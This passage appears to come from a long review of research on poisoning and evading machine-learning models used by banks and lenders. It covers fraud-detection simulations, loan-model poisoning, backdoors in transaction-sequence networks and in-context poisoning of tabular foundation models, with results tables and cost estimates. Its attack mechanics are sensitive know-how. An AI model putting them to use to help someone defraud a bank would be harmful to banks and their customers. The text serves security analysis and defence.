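Paladini and colleagues claim in their abstract that the attack works even with "minimal knowledge" of the target system. This is true of the model itself, since the thief knew neither its type nor its settings, but the rest of the setup was more favorable to the thief.

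The thief trained the surrogate on 588,211 transfers from 2012 and 2013. These records were only about two years old and, as Paladini and colleagues acknowledge, came from the same bank as the detectors' data. They also acknowledge that such data is hard to obtain, because banks don't publish it. A criminal would have to steal it or use records from elsewhere, and the study did not test how well a surrogate trained on another bank's customers would work.

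Paladini and colleagues also used the same procedure to generate artificial frauds for both datasets, so the thief's surrogate model and the bank's models learned similar fraud patterns. Models trained on the fraud records of two real organisations might differ more. If so, a transaction's passing the surrogate would be weaker evidence that it would pass the bank's models.

The features also overlapped heavily. Paladini and colleagues assumed that the black-box thief would calculate features in the same way as the bank, and then let the surrogate select its own set, which came to 25. According to the published lists, the bank's detector used between 18 and 23 of these, depending on the model, or 56% to 70% of its own features. Many of the features the surrogate lacked measured similar things over a different number of days. This would explain why the grey-box thief gained so little from the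 full list.

An outsider might guess that a detector uses totals and averages of recent payments, because they are an obvious choice. But unlike the simulated detectors, a bank's detector may also use information that a thief wouldn't think of or couldn't calculate, such as how a customer types or whether other customers have reported the receiving account.

The thief's control over the accounts is a more reasonable assumption. Banking malware can do what the simulation requires, and a thief who uses it can also see the victim's past transfers. The result doesn't apply to a thief who has only a stolen card number.

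The least realistic assumption is probably that victims never report the fraud themselves. In the simulation, a victim is protected only if the detector flags a transfer. Paladini and colleagues justify this by saying that bank staff usually review only flagged transfers, but customers could also notice the missing money when they check their balance. In the black-box case with the largest losses, the detector failed to protect about 13 of the 30 victims. If most of the €349,876 came from them, they lost up to €27,000 each over two months without reporting it to the bank.

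Complaints would stop the theft and also let the bank train on the transfer as a fraud. If transfer fraud were discovered as quickly as the card fraud that Nguyen and colleagues measured, most of the attacks would end before the first two-weekly refit, and the bank would train on very few mislabelled thefts.

This attacker is closer to grey-box than to black-box in the NIST taxonomy. The simulation shows what a thief could do if they controlled dozens of accounts and had an old copy of the bank's records, and if the bank's customers didn't complain.

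### Follow-up theses from Milan

Two master's theses from the same research group extended the simulation. One, *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Ventura, 2021–22), used eight detectors, 15 victims and two runs per setting. The attacker could control more details of each transfer and had a surrogate that combined 20 models trained on different samples of the data.

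In the simulated black-box tests, the thief took between €412,814 and €4,810,805 from 11 customers who mostly sent money within Italy, but at most €114,075, and sometimes nothing, from the four who mostly sent money abroad. The support vector machine and the logistic regression blocked every foreign fraud in most of these tests.

Some of the stolen sums are hard to believe. In one white-box test, the thief took more than €45 million from the 11 domestic customers, an average of over €4 million each. The transfer records that Paladini and colleagues describe don't include account balances, so a simulation based on them can't directly stop a thief from taking more than a customer has. Ventura also warns that generating the artificial frauds differently would probably have produced very different results.

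Ventura reports that the white-box thief in an earlier thesis, by one of Paladini's co-authors, took at most about €750,000 from domestic victims, out of 30 victims in total. Ventura's own thief took up to about €2.7 million from 11 victims in the same setting. Neither bank defences nor criminals had changed between the two theses, so the difference comes from how the researchers designed the thief and chose the victims. Because the estimates vary this much with design choices, they are a poor guide to what a real bank would lose.

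The detectors also ranked differently in the two studies. In Paladini and colleagues' tests, the random forest was among the safest and the support vector machine lost the most. In Ventura's black-box tests, the random forest suffered the largest single loss and the support vector machine usually lost the least. Ventura attributes this to the support vector machine's many false alarms, an explanation that fits the pattern in Paladini and colleagues' results. Neither study shows that one type of model is inherently safer.

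*AdvBench* (Biarese, 2022–23) compared ways of designing the fraudulent transfers, using five detectors that the bank retrained every two weeks. Some methods only check whether the surrogate would accept a transfer. Others use the surrogate's gradient, which shows how to change the transfer to lower its fraud score fastest. Attackers using the gradient stole far less, except when they knew everything about the detector. Biarese suggests that this was because the surrogate they used was less accurate.

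### Poisoning or repeated evasion?

Once the bank has accepted one fraudulent transfer, the next may have a better chance for two reasons. The detector may learn from the mislabelled record when the bank retrains it, which is poisoning. The transfer also becomes part of the victim's payment history, from which the bank calculates the detector's inputs. This second effect is evasion, and it occurs even if the bank never retrains the detector. For example, if a customer made four transfers last month averaging €500 and the bank then accepts a theft of €900, the average rises to €580 and another large transfer looks less unusual.

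An obvious way to tell the two apart is to repeat the attack against a frozen detector, one that the bank never refits. Paladini and colleagues ran only the weekly and two-weekly versions. Even a frozen detector would be an imperfect comparison, because it would also miss out on new honest data. It would be better to keep refitting the detector but remove the thefts from its training set, while leaving them in the customers' histories:

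$$\text{effect of poisoning} = L_{\text{thefts in training}} - L_{\text{thefts removed from training}}$$

Here $L$ is the total amount stolen, and everything else about the attack stays the same. Without such a comparison, the losses in the table are the combined result of evasion and poisoning.

Paladini and colleagues do report how fast the thefts grew. Their measure averages the relative change from one week to the next:

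$$\text{weekly increase} = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{w \in W} \frac{S_{w+1}-S_w}{S_w}$$

$S_w$ is the amount stolen in week $w$, and $W$ is the set of weeks. In the black-box tests, the result was between 21% and 128%. But the thief planned to send larger and more frequent transfers in each round, so the thefts would have grown even if the detector had stayed the same and kept missing them.

The timing of the detections suggests that evasion accounted for much of the attacks' success. In 16 of the 18 black-box combinations, the median detected transfer came less than 14 days into the attack. The bank refitted its detector every two weeks, so in those tests at least half of the detections happened before poisoning could have any effect. Whether a victim escaped early losses depended largely on how well the surrogate matched an unpoisoned detector.

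In Ventura's white-box tests, the thief started a new and more ambitious round each time the bank retrained, so a bank that retrained weekly also faced twice as many rounds. In the black-box tests, the thief didn't know the bank's schedule and worked to a weekly one, apparently regardless of how often the bank retrained. The table shows the amounts taken from domestic victims by the more cautious version of the attack, which increased both the size and the number of transfers.

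| Detector | White-box, bank retrains weekly | White-box, every two weeks | Black-box, bank retrains weekly | Black-box, every two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | €8.73m | €2.07m | €1.66m | €1.53m |
| XGBoost | €6.33m | €1.68m | €1.02m | €1.21m |
| LightGBM | €8.89m | €2.19m | €0.85m | €0.73m |
| CatBoost | €8.72m | €1.99m | €1.43m | €1.50m |
| Support vector machine | €5.55m | €0.97m | €0.49m | €0.51m |
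| Neural network | €8.12m | €2.09m | €1.01m | €1.17m |
| Logistic regression | €11.26m | €2.67m | €1.59m | €1.66m |
| Active learning | €10.55m | €2.14m | €1.53m | €1.53m |

(LightGBM and CatBoost are two more kinds of gradient-boosted trees.)

When the thief's pace changed along with the bank's, weekly retraining was associated with losses about four to six times as high as retraining half as often. When the thief's pace stayed the same, the difference was less than 20%, and weekly retraining sometimes raised losses and sometimes lowered them. In the more aggressive version of the black-box attack, the differences reached almost 50% but also went in both directions. If retraining on poisoned data had been the main cause of the losses, one would expect a bank that retrained twice as often to lose consistently more.

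This is only indirect evidence. Frequent retraining also helps the bank, because the detector learns from new legitimate data and from the frauds it has caught. This could hide some of the harm from poisoning. A bank that retrains every two weeks still trains on the thief's records, but it does so later.

Paladini and colleagues' models were also small. The XGBoost detector had 32 trees, each of which could divide transfers into at most four groups, and the logistic regression had 32 features. Models this small have little capacity to learn an exception that applies to only a few victims.

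It would also help to test whether the detector became worse at catching other criminals who target other customers, as it should have if the attack changed the bank-wide model. Paladini and colleagues' attack measures cover only the thief's own transfers, so they don't show whether this happened. This matters to a bank because damage confined to 30 hijacked accounts is a much smaller problem than a detector that misses more fraud across all customers.

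Paladini and colleagues believe poisoning mattered. They observe that once a thief gets a first transfer past the detector, later and larger ones tend to succeed, and they interpret this as the detector adapting to the thief's behaviour. But the victims' altered histories would produce the same pattern. Poisoning may well have contributed, but the simulation is much stronger evidence that a well-prepared thief can repeatedly evade a detector than that a black-box outsider can corrupt one.

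### Training the detector on artificial frauds

Paladini and colleagues also tested a defence meant to show the detector careful imitations of genuine transfers before a real thief attempts them. Before each refit, the bank takes some genuine transfers and changes details that a thief would struggle to copy, such as the receiving account and the internet connection, but keeps the amount and the time. It then checks which of these artificial frauds fool the current detector and adds those to the training data, labelled as fraud.

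The results differed widely between detectors. These are averages over the three levels of aggressiveness in the black-box tests:

| Detector | Average loss without the defence | Average loss with it | Change | Victims protected with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | €186,672 | €1,330 | −99% | 99% |
| Random forest | €54,713 | €3,836 | −93% | 99% |
| Support vector machine | €290,799 | €24,991 | −91% | 97% |
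| Logistic regression | €256,465 | €62,960 | −75% | 90% |
| Neural network | €266,840 | €113,868 | −57% | 81% |
| Active learning | €52,816 | €49,463 | −6% | 87% |

With the defence, the detectors usually caught the thief within three days, long before the next refit. So most of the benefit came from stopping the first evasion attempt, which also prevented any later poisoning. The defence was weaker against thieves who were not caught early. Paladini and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that catching later transfers may require a different approach.

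The defence helped the active learning detector little on average, and in one black-box setting the detector's losses rose by 32%. That increase is within the range that Paladini and colleagues elsewhere attribute to the choice of victims, so the defence may have had no effect on this detector.

The defence also increased false alarms by between 13% and 83%, depending on the detector. Since the detectors already raised more than a hundred false alarms a day, a bank would have to hire more investigators, leave more alerts unchecked or hold up more honest payments. Paladini and colleagues limited the increase by choosing, for each detector, a version of the defence that at most doubled its false alarms.

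The defence cut average losses by 24% to 76% even against a white-box thief who knew about it, because the thief could find fewer transfers that would pass. The detectors still flagged none of this thief's victims.

Two more conventional defences did not work. Filters that look for outliers in the training data brought no consistent benefit, because the thief had designed the transfers to look like the victim's normal behaviour. For the neural network, Paladini and colleagues tried a standard form of adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered in small, mathematically chosen ways. Average black-box losses were 13% higher than without it. They think this is because such changes look nothing like the transfers a thief can actually make.

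Paladini and colleagues' defence works better because it is designed for this particular simulated thief. The artificial frauds differ from genuine transfers in the details that the thief could not imitate. Ventura's attacker could imitate some of these details, including those that describe the victim's internet connection, so the defence might catch fewer of that attacker's transfers. Paladini and colleagues list attackers who adapt to the defence as a subject for further work.

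## Experiments on credit and loan models

Researchers have poisoned models trained on real loan records, even when the attacker never saw the lender's data. But the attacker in these experiments could write anything into the training set. A real borrower can add a record of a repaid loan only by getting a loan and repaying it. This makes a credit model a much more expensive target than the transfer system that Paladini and colleagues simulated, where each successful theft also added a wrongly labelled record.

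### Poisoning predictions of loan interest rates

In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) attacked linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. One of their three datasets came from Lending Club, an American peer-to-peer lending platform. The model predicted a loan's interest rate, not whether the borrower would default.

The full dataset has 887,383 loans, but the attack experiments used only 1,400 records, a third of them for training. Poisoned records made up 4% to 20% of the training set. The attacker therefore added roughly 20 to 120 records to about 470 clean ones, to make predictions worse for everybody.

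The black-box attacker didn't have the training records or the fitted model, so they solved the two-level optimisation problem on a substitute dataset. They did know the features and the learning algorithm, which makes them a grey-box attacker in the NIST taxonomy. On the loan data, poison designed on the substitute worked about as well as poison designed on the real training set, causing between 0.99 and 1.11 times the error. In contrast, Suciu and colleagues' malware attacker succeeded only about half as often with substitute records as an attacker with full knowledge. A linear model with 89 features probably comes out much the same whichever sample of Lending Club loans the attacker uses.

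The table shows the mean squared error of LASSO regression after attacks that used the real training data. Interest rates are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Attack on the loan model | 12% poisoned | 16% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, adapted to regression | 0.026 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Best new optimisation method | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.038 |

A larger sample of Lending Club loans provides a baseline for these errors. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) used 396,030 loans with rates from 5.32% to 30.99% and a standard deviation of 4.47 percentage points. A model that predicted the average rate for every loan would have an error of $(4.47/25.67)^2$, or about 0.030. Assuming the two samples are similar, a poison share of 12% made the model about as accurate as predicting the average rate for every loan, and a share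 of 20% made it less accurate than that.

Across all of Jagielski and colleagues' experiments, poisoning raised a model's error to as much as 155.7 times that of the clean model, but that result almost certainly doesn't come from the loan data. They observe that all their attacks were less effective on datasets like the loan data, because the clean model was already inaccurate.

The attacker could also choose the interest rate on each planted record. On a real platform the lender sets the rate, so a borrower can't plant a record of a low-interest loan unless a lender offers them one. The features also included the amount of principal the borrower had paid off, which a lender can't know when it prices a loan. The experiment shows that someone who can insert records can easily corrupt a linear model of loan data, but it doesn't test whether a borrower could insert them.

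### Removing the records that fit worst

Jagielski and colleagues also designed a defence called TRIM. It assumes that the training set has $n$ clean records and $p$ poisoned ones, and looks for the $n$ records that a single model can fit best:

$$\min_{\theta,\, I}\; \mathcal{L}(D_I, \theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |I| = n$$

Here $D_I$ is the chosen subset of records and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. Trying every subset would take far too long, so TRIM alternates between the two unknowns:

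1. Fit a model to $n$ records chosen at random.
2. Measure how badly that model predicts every record, and keep the $n$ it predicts best.
3. Refit the model to those records, and repeat until the error stops changing.

Some poisoned records may remain after TRIM is applied, but only those close to what the model already predicts, and these do little damage. With TRIM, the error stayed within 1% of the clean model's for the two main types of regression on all three datasets. Older methods for handling outliers were unreliable. On house prices, one of them more than tripled the error compared with using no defence.

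If $\alpha$ is the number of poisoned records per clean record, the best solution to the problem above is mathematically guaranteed to have an error of at most $1/(1-\alpha)$ times the clean model's training loss, measured on at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the clean records. For $\alpha = 0.2$, that factor is 1.25. But TRIM may not find the best solution, and then the guarantee doesn't apply.

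A more practical problem is that TRIM needs the number of poisoned records as an input, which a bank would have to guess. If the guess is too high, the bank throws away honest records. This could be particularly harmful in a model of defaults, where the worst-predicted records would mostly be those of safe-looking borrowers who failed to repay. About a fifth of the loans in Niewzwaag and colleagues' data ended in default. If a lender with such data removed 1% of its records and they all happened to be defaults, it would lose 5% of its examples of default, the outcome it most needs to predict.

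Later experiments relaxed the assumption that the attacker knows the learning algorithm. Demontis and colleagues showed that poisoned data designed for one kind of classifier can also work against another, though they did not test this on loan data. The next study showed the same for an attack with a different aim.

### Poisoning a model's fairness

Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, tried to make a model treat two groups of people more unequally while keeping it fairly accurate overall. They start from a common measure of unequal treatment:

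$$D = \frac{P(\text{favourable decision} \mid \text{disadvantaged group})}{P(\text{favourable decision} \mid \text{advantaged group})}$$

If a lender approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, $D$ is 0.75. Under a rule of thumb from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. The attacker tries to lower $D$ with records designed to push the model towards refusing the disadvantaged group and accepting the advantaged one.

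Solans and colleagues tested the black-box version with an attacker who sent no queries to the target and trained a logistic regression as a surrogate on data from the same source as the target's. They used two kinds of data, neither of them financial. The synthetic datasets had 2,000 samples each, half of them for training. The other data came from COMPAS, which holds records of 6,167 offenders in Broward County, Florida, labelled by whether police rearrested them within two years.

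The attack increased unfairness on both datasets, usually with only a moderate loss of accuracy. On the offender data, the black-box attack became erratic once the poison share passed about 20%, and accuracy sometimes fell so far that the model's owner would easily notice. The poison transferred well from the surrogate to naive Bayes and support vector machine classifiers, but had less effect on decision trees and random forests. The random forest result agrees with the findings of Demontis and colleagues.

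This attack would be more useful for sabotage than for theft, since the main harm to a lender would be complaints and legal trouble. It also requires control of the labels. In a credit version, for example, the attacker would need many borrowers from the disadvantaged group to default.

### The claim that attackers could invert default labels

In their survey of attacks on financial AI, *When AI Meets Wall Street*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write that attackers "might invert default labels on specific historical profiles" so that a lending model approves risky loans or refuses good borrowers.

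The only work cited for this is a 2024 paper by Patil and colleagues on federated credit scoring. In federated learning, several institutions train a shared model while each keeps its own records and labels. A lender in such a group could relabel its own loans before training, but its customers could not change those labels.

Zeng and colleagues describe other poisoning experiments, four of which are relevant to the claim: those by Gallagher and colleagues (2022), Kure and colleagues (2025), Zhan and colleagues (2024) and Chen and colleagues (2024). The table is based on the survey's descriptions.

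| Experiment | Data | What the attacker controls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallagher and colleagues | Stock prices and futures returns | "Buy" and "sell" labels on past data | Swapping 10% of labels increased losses by more than 130% |
| Kure and colleagues | Insurance claims, and images | Labels on existing records | Swapping 5% of labels on claims cut the share of frauds caught from 88% to 47% |
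| Zhan and colleagues | Synthetic points with two features | A few new records in each round of retraining | The error rate reached 0.73% by round 10 and 30% by round 15 |
| Chen and colleagues | Lending Club loans and a second dataset, Zhongyuan | One participant's part of a federated training process | A backdoor worked in over 90% of attempts |

Only Chen and colleagues used Lending Club data, and their attacker took part in training the model. The attacker couldn't see the labels but guessed them from the gradients exchanged during training, which a loan applicant never receives.

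The first two experiments assume that the attacker can edit labels directly. Zeng and colleagues suggest that random label-flipping suits "black-box financial scenarios" because it requires no information about the model. But normally only an insider or an intruder could change the labels.

Zhan and colleagues' attacker is the closest to an outsider, since the attacker only adds new records and waits for the model to retrain. Zeng and colleagues list "dynamic credit scoring" as a target of this attack and give the category their highest risk rating. For credit scoring, though, the evidence behind that rating is an experiment on artificial points with two features, a much simpler setting than a lender's model.

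The poisoning experiments from 2025 and 2026 that Zeng and colleagues survey mostly use images, and they mention no lending data in any of them. Other experiments may well have used lending data, since a survey of all financial AI can't cover every paper on credit.

### What it costs to create a repayment record

Only granted loans get a repayment label (the problem of selective labels), so every record the attacker plants requires a real loan. For loans that the attacker repays in one sum at the end, the interest bill is

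$$C = s\,N\,L\,r\,t$$

where $s$ is the poison share, $N$ is the total number of training records, $L$ is the size of each loan, $r$ is the annual interest rate and $t$ is the length of the loan in years.

Suppose a lender trains on 100,000 records and the attacker wants to supply 1% of them. They need 1,000 loans. At €5,000 each, that is €5 million of approved credit. If the attacker repays everything after a year at 12%, the interest comes to €600,000. For the range of poison shares that Jagielski and colleagues tested, the bill would be much higher:

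| Poison share | Loans needed | Approved credit | Interest for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | €5 million | €600,000 |
| 4% | 4,000 | €20 million | €2.4 million |
| 20% | 20,000 | €100 million | €12 million |

These figures are only illustrative. Repaying in equal monthly instalments would reduce the €600,000 to about €331,000, because the debt shrinks during the year. Smaller loans would also be cheaper, and the attacker could earn some interest on the borrowed money. But no lender gives one person 1,000 loans, so the attacker also needs 1,000 recruits or synthetic identities that can pass identity checks.

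The attacker also gets little influence for the money, because the lender expected the loan to be repaid. In a logistic regression, a record's effect on the model's weights is proportional to the difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. If the model predicts a 5% chance of default, that difference is 0.05 for a repaid loan and 0.95 for a default, so it takes 19 repaid loans to balance one default.

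Suppose the lender has 10,000 loans to the kind of borrower the attacker is imitating, and 500 of them defaulted. After the attacker adds 1,000 repaid loans, the default rate in that group falls from 5% to about 4.5%. This might get a few borderline applicants approved. To recover €600,000, the attacker would have to get 120 loans of €5,000 that the lender would otherwise have refused, and default on all of them.

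An attacker could, with less effort, use the same money to build their own credit history. Repaying a loan makes it easier for the borrower to get a larger one later, even if the model never changes. This is evasion, and it doesn't depend on the share of training data that is poisoned.

Defaulting on purpose has much more effect per record, and the attacker keeps the money. But it trains the model to reject similar applicants, whereas a thief wants them approved. Anyone who can already get 1,000 loans approved and disappear with the money also doesn't need to poison the model. A saboteur might want honest borrowers to be refused, but a lender that had just lost €5 million on 1,000 similar loans would probably investigate before retraining the model.

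Another obstacle is that labels arrive slowly. If loans last one year and the lender refits its model once a year, an attack could take about two years, and the attacker would be unable to tell in the meantime whether it was still working.

### Cheaper routes through third-party data

Lenders also train models on data they don't collect themselves. Niewzwaag and colleagues mention that newer credit models can assess people with little credit history from their mobile phone use, utility payments and digital footprints. Some of this data would be much cheaper to influence than loan records, since anyone can pay a phone bill on time.

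However, this usually changes only the features of a record. The label still comes from the lender's own loan, so the attacker must also take out that loan. Otherwise, improving a person's credit file only helps their next application, which is again evasion.

The attack would cost much less if the lender bought scores from a credit agency whose model is trained on many kinds of debt, because a €100 store account might then produce a training label. At 12%, a thousand of these accounts would cost €12,000 in interest over a year instead of €600,000. But such an agency presumably holds far more records than a single lender. If it held 10 million, the 1,000 poisoned accounts would make up 0.01% of them, and they would have even less influence if the agency gave small debts less weight.

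A borrower could also try to remove a true label by disputing a default on their credit file, but each record would require a successful false dispute. Chen and colleagues' federated experiment suggests that a company that supplies data to lenders could do far more, but it would be a business partner with access to the training process, not an outsider watching decisions. None of the experiments above measured how much an ordinary borrower could achieve through any of these routes.

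### Lying on the application instead

Niewzwaag and colleagues tested the simpler alternative, in which applicants alter their details and the model stays the same. They trained three models on the Lending Club data to predict whether borrowers would repay. They then altered only features an applicant could plausibly misstate or change, such as income, existing debt and the purpose of the loan.

The table shows the share of eventual defaulters that each model correctly flagged.

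| Model | Original details | Changes that follow the model's gradient | Smallest changes that should flip the decision | Random extreme values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 75.8% | 65.0% | 56.2% | 73.7% |
| Neural network | 77.3% | 69.8% | 75.1% | 74.8% |
| Transformer | 75.9% | 65.6% | 50.5% | 73.9% |

(A transformer is the type of neural network behind modern language models, here adapted to tables.)

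The two more effective attacks use the model's internal calculations, which an applicant with black-box access can't see. The random changes require no knowledge of the model, but they reduced detection by only two or three percentage points. They also made every model predict more defaults overall, so someone who lied at random could easily hurt their own chances. A real applicant would do better than random, since it is obvious that a higher income helps. The study doesn't include an attacker who plans the changes on a surrogate model, so it doesn't show how much a well-prepared outsider could gain.

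Part of the study tested a defence in which the lender adds altered records to the training data so that the model learns to recognise manipulated applications. These records made up 20% of the training data but, unlike poisoned data, were created by the lender and correctly labelled. With this training, the transformer flagged 94% of defaulters whose details had been altered using gradients, up from 66%. Niewzwaag and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the model learning to spot alterations of a fixed size, which real applicants wouldn't necessarily make. Training on gradient-based changes didn't make the models noticeably better at handling random ones.

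Lying on a loan application is also far cheaper than poisoning the model, and it works on the first application. But unlike an unnoticed card fraud, a successful lie doesn't normally leave a false label behind. If the borrower never repays, the lender notices and records a default. At the next refit, the model learns that similar applications tend to end in default, unless the lender classifies the loan as fraud and removes it from the training data.

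## Experiments on neural, tabular foundation and language models

Someone who plants a record in the training data of a conventional card-fraud or credit model has to wait for the bank to label it and refit the model. Some newer models don't need to be refitted, and others learn from text that anyone can publish. Either property could give an outsider a way to insert data that older bank models lack. But in the strongest results so far, the attacker controlled the training process, the labels or the model's news feed, which a bank's customer normally can't do.

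### Hidden backdoors in transaction-sequence networks

A sequence network processes a customer's payments one after another, much as a language model processes words. This gives customers more direct control over the model's input, because each purchase is a separate entry in the sequence, whereas in most fraud detectors it only slightly changes a total or an average. The route into the training data is the same, since the records are still the customer's own payments.

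*Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (Kovtun, Ermilova and colleagues, 2023) planted backdoors in neural networks trained on three public datasets of bank customers' transaction histories. Each history is a list of merchant category codes, which show what kind of business the customer paid. The networks predicted whether a customer would leave the bank, which of two age groups they belonged to, or whether they were married, but none predicted fraud or default.

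In the simplest attack, the researchers added a short pattern of codes to 10% of the training sequences and reversed those customers' labels. They also tried two attacks that tamper with the model itself. The "altered codes" attack retrains only the numbers that represent two rare codes in a finished model. The "hidden output" attack builds a network with an extra output for sequences that contain the pattern, plus a detector that selects which output to use.

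| Prediction | Customers | Accuracy of clean models | Wrong answers after the trigger, altered codes | Wrong answers after the trigger, hidden output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the bank | 3,890 | 55–64% | 41–67% | 99% |
| Age group | 29,862 | 58–64% | 48–76% | 95% |
| Marital status | 721,580 | 62–63% | 82–86% | 99.9% |

(The ranges cover four types of network. Kovtun and colleagues tested the hidden output on one type only.)

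The altered codes did not reduce accuracy on ordinary customers, and the hidden output reduced it by at most 1.3 percentage points. But the clean models were only moderately better than chance. A model with 62% accuracy gives the wrong answer 38% of the time even without an attack, so the lowest result in the table, 41%, means that the backdoor barely worked. Kovtun and colleagues also report that the attack that changed only the training data failed in some runs, particularly for two of the network types.

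The most reliable attacks therefore require someone who can replace the bank's model with their own, such as an insider or a dishonest supplier. Even the data-only attack needs control over a tenth of the training records, including their labels. Models that predict which customers will leave are a partial exception, because customers determine that label themselves by closing their accounts. But a thief would gain little from poisoning such a model, and a tenth of the customers would have to take part.

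### Predicting from labelled examples

A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained once, mostly on artificial tables. A company can then use it on its own tables without further training. For example, a bank could give it a new loan application along with a few thousand past applications and their outcomes. The model uses these labelled examples, called context rows, to predict the outcome of the new application in a single step.

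Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked two such models, TabPFN and TabICL. TabPFN's prediction is a weighted vote of the context rows. The weight of row $j$ is

$$a_j = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\exp\left(q_h \cdot k_{h,j}/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_i \exp\left(q_h \cdot k_{h,i}/\sqrt{d}\right)}$$

Here $q_h$ and $k_{h,j}$ are lists of $d$ numbers that the network computes for the new case and for row $j$. The better they match, the more weight the row gets. The model makes $H = 6$ such comparisons and averages them. All the weights add up to 1, so the probability of an outcome is the total weight of the rows that carry it:

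$$P(\text{repaid}) = \sum_{j:\; y_j = \text{repaid}} a_j$$

where $y_j$ is the label of row $j$. If the "repaid" rows hold more than half of the weight, the model predicts repayment. (TabPFN repeats this with eight differently prepared versions of the table and averages the results.)

The number of rows with each label therefore matters less than how closely the rows match the new case. If all 2,400 rows counted equally, each would have a weight of 0.04%, but a very close match can get hundreds of times as much. The context rows also affect one another's numbers before the vote, so a planted row can change the weight of genuine rows too.

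### One to three wrong labels

Alparslan used 30 public datasets, each with two possible outcomes, and gave the models between 432 and 2,400 context rows. For each of 1,480 test cases, he replaced one to five random context rows with exact copies of the case, labelled with the wrong outcome. The table shows how often this reversed a correct prediction. The first figure in each cell is for TabICL and the second for TabPFN.

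| Data | One wrong row | Two wrong rows | Three wrong rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 30 datasets | 53% / 65% | 79% / 90% | 94% / 97% |
| Borrowers ("credit") | 3% / 15% | 20% / 39% | 90% / 73% |
| Card payments ("creditcard") | 55% / 63% | 93% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Company bankruptcy ("polish_companies") | 65% / 70% | 98% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

With five wrong rows, the average reached 99% for both models. Predictions for other cases hardly changed, so a bank that monitored only overall performance would not notice the attack.

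To check that the label caused the effect, Alparslan repeated the experiment with control rows, which were the same copies with the correct label. Across all datasets, models and numbers of copies, the control rows reversed only one correct prediction. A single control row also corrected 79% of TabICL's mistakes and 84% of TabPFN's. So a copy tends to move the model's prediction towards the copy's label, whether or not that label is correct.

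TabPFN's weights show how one planted row can reverse a prediction despite thousands of genuine rows. In the cases where this happened, rows with the wrong label originally had 11% of the weight. After the attack, the planted row had 31% and the genuine rows with the wrong label had 45%. The planted row therefore worked mainly by increasing the weight on other rows. When three copies were planted, they had 72% of the weight between them, which was enough to reverse the prediction without this increase.

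TabICL has no vote that researchers can read directly, because a small network makes the final decision from a numerical summary of the new case. The planted row pulls that summary towards the wrong class. Before the attack, about one of the 25 genuine rows most similar to the new case had the wrong class's label. In the cases where one planted row reversed the decision, about 21 of the 25 had that label afterwards.

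The card-payment result is less alarming because only five of the 30 test cases were frauds. Most of the reversals therefore turned a genuine payment into a supposed fraud, whereas a thief wants a fraud to pass as genuine. The borrower data were also much harder to attack with one or two rows, although it isn't clear why. Models trained on clean data were less accurate on the borrower data than on most datasets, but another dataset with similar accuracy was easy to attack.

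Conventional models had the same weakness when Alparslan trained them on the poisoned rows. One row reversed 98.7% of a random forest's correct predictions, 52% of CatBoost's and 1.8% of a logistic regression's. Each tree in a standard forest trains on a random sample that includes a given record about 63% of the time, so the wrong label wins the vote if every tree trained on the copy predicts it. This could explain why the forest was so vulnerable, even though Khan and Abusaqer found that random wrong labels hardly affected forests. In a logistic regression, thousands of correctly labelled records dilute the effect of one wrong label.

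Tabular foundation models are therefore not unusually easy to mislead. Unlike in ordinary training, however, a planted row takes effect at the next prediction, and the attacker may be able to delete it afterwards. This requires a "live" context, meaning one that the model reads from a table the bank keeps updating. If the bank fixes the context in advance, the attacker has to insert the row before then, much as with ordinary training.

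### Label flipping and backdoors compared

Placing a copy of one case is different from mislabelling records at random. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, tested random mislabelling and backdoors on TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL. The models had to tell attacks from harmless activity in two datasets of computer-network traffic. Each result was the average of five runs with 2,000 context rows.

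Nassiri and colleagues found that labelling some attacks as harmless did little damage at low rates. On one dataset, CIC-IDS2017, TabPFN-2.5 had an accuracy of 99.9% and TabICL 99.1% when the mislabelling rate was 5%. At 20%, accuracy was 98.9% and 88.2%. This doesn't contradict Alparslan's results, because Nassiri and colleagues spread the wrong labels over many rows and measured the accuracy of all predictions. Alparslan put the wrong label on a copy of the case whose prediction he wanted to change, and his success rates count only that case. He also found that predictions for other cases hardly changed when few labels were wrong.

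To create the backdoor, Nassiri and colleagues added an artificial pattern to ten context rows (0.5%) and labelled those rows harmless. They then added the same pattern to new attacks.

| Dataset | TabPFN-2.5: attacks accepted as harmless | TabICL: attacks accepted as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | 95.9% | 99.7% |
| N-BaIoT | 100% | 99.7% |

Accuracy on traffic without the pattern barely changed, but the main version of the attack used values far outside the normal range as its pattern. A bank might notice such values, and many of its features are totals that a customer can't set freely.

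The researchers also trained XGBoost, but on clean data, so the fact that the backdoor never worked on it doesn't show whether XGBoost resists poisoning. They cite other work in which backdoors were effective against it.

Another experiment by Nassiri and colleagues is closer to what honest-looking customers could contribute. The attacker could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows entered the context, and chose those most similar to the opposite class. Even when these rows made up 20% of the context, overall accuracy stayed above 99%. They warn that other ways of choosing rows might work better, but this result suggests that borderline honest records do much less damage than false labels.

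Evasion worked on all three models, including XGBoost. The researchers trained a surrogate on each model's probability scores and used it to alter new cases. On one dataset, the share of predictions that changed was up to 54 percentage points higher than with random alterations of the same size. The test shows that the models are sensitive to altered inputs, but not that a bank's customer could exploit this, because customers rarely see such scores and the attacker in the test could change every feature.

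### Who could place a row in a bank's context

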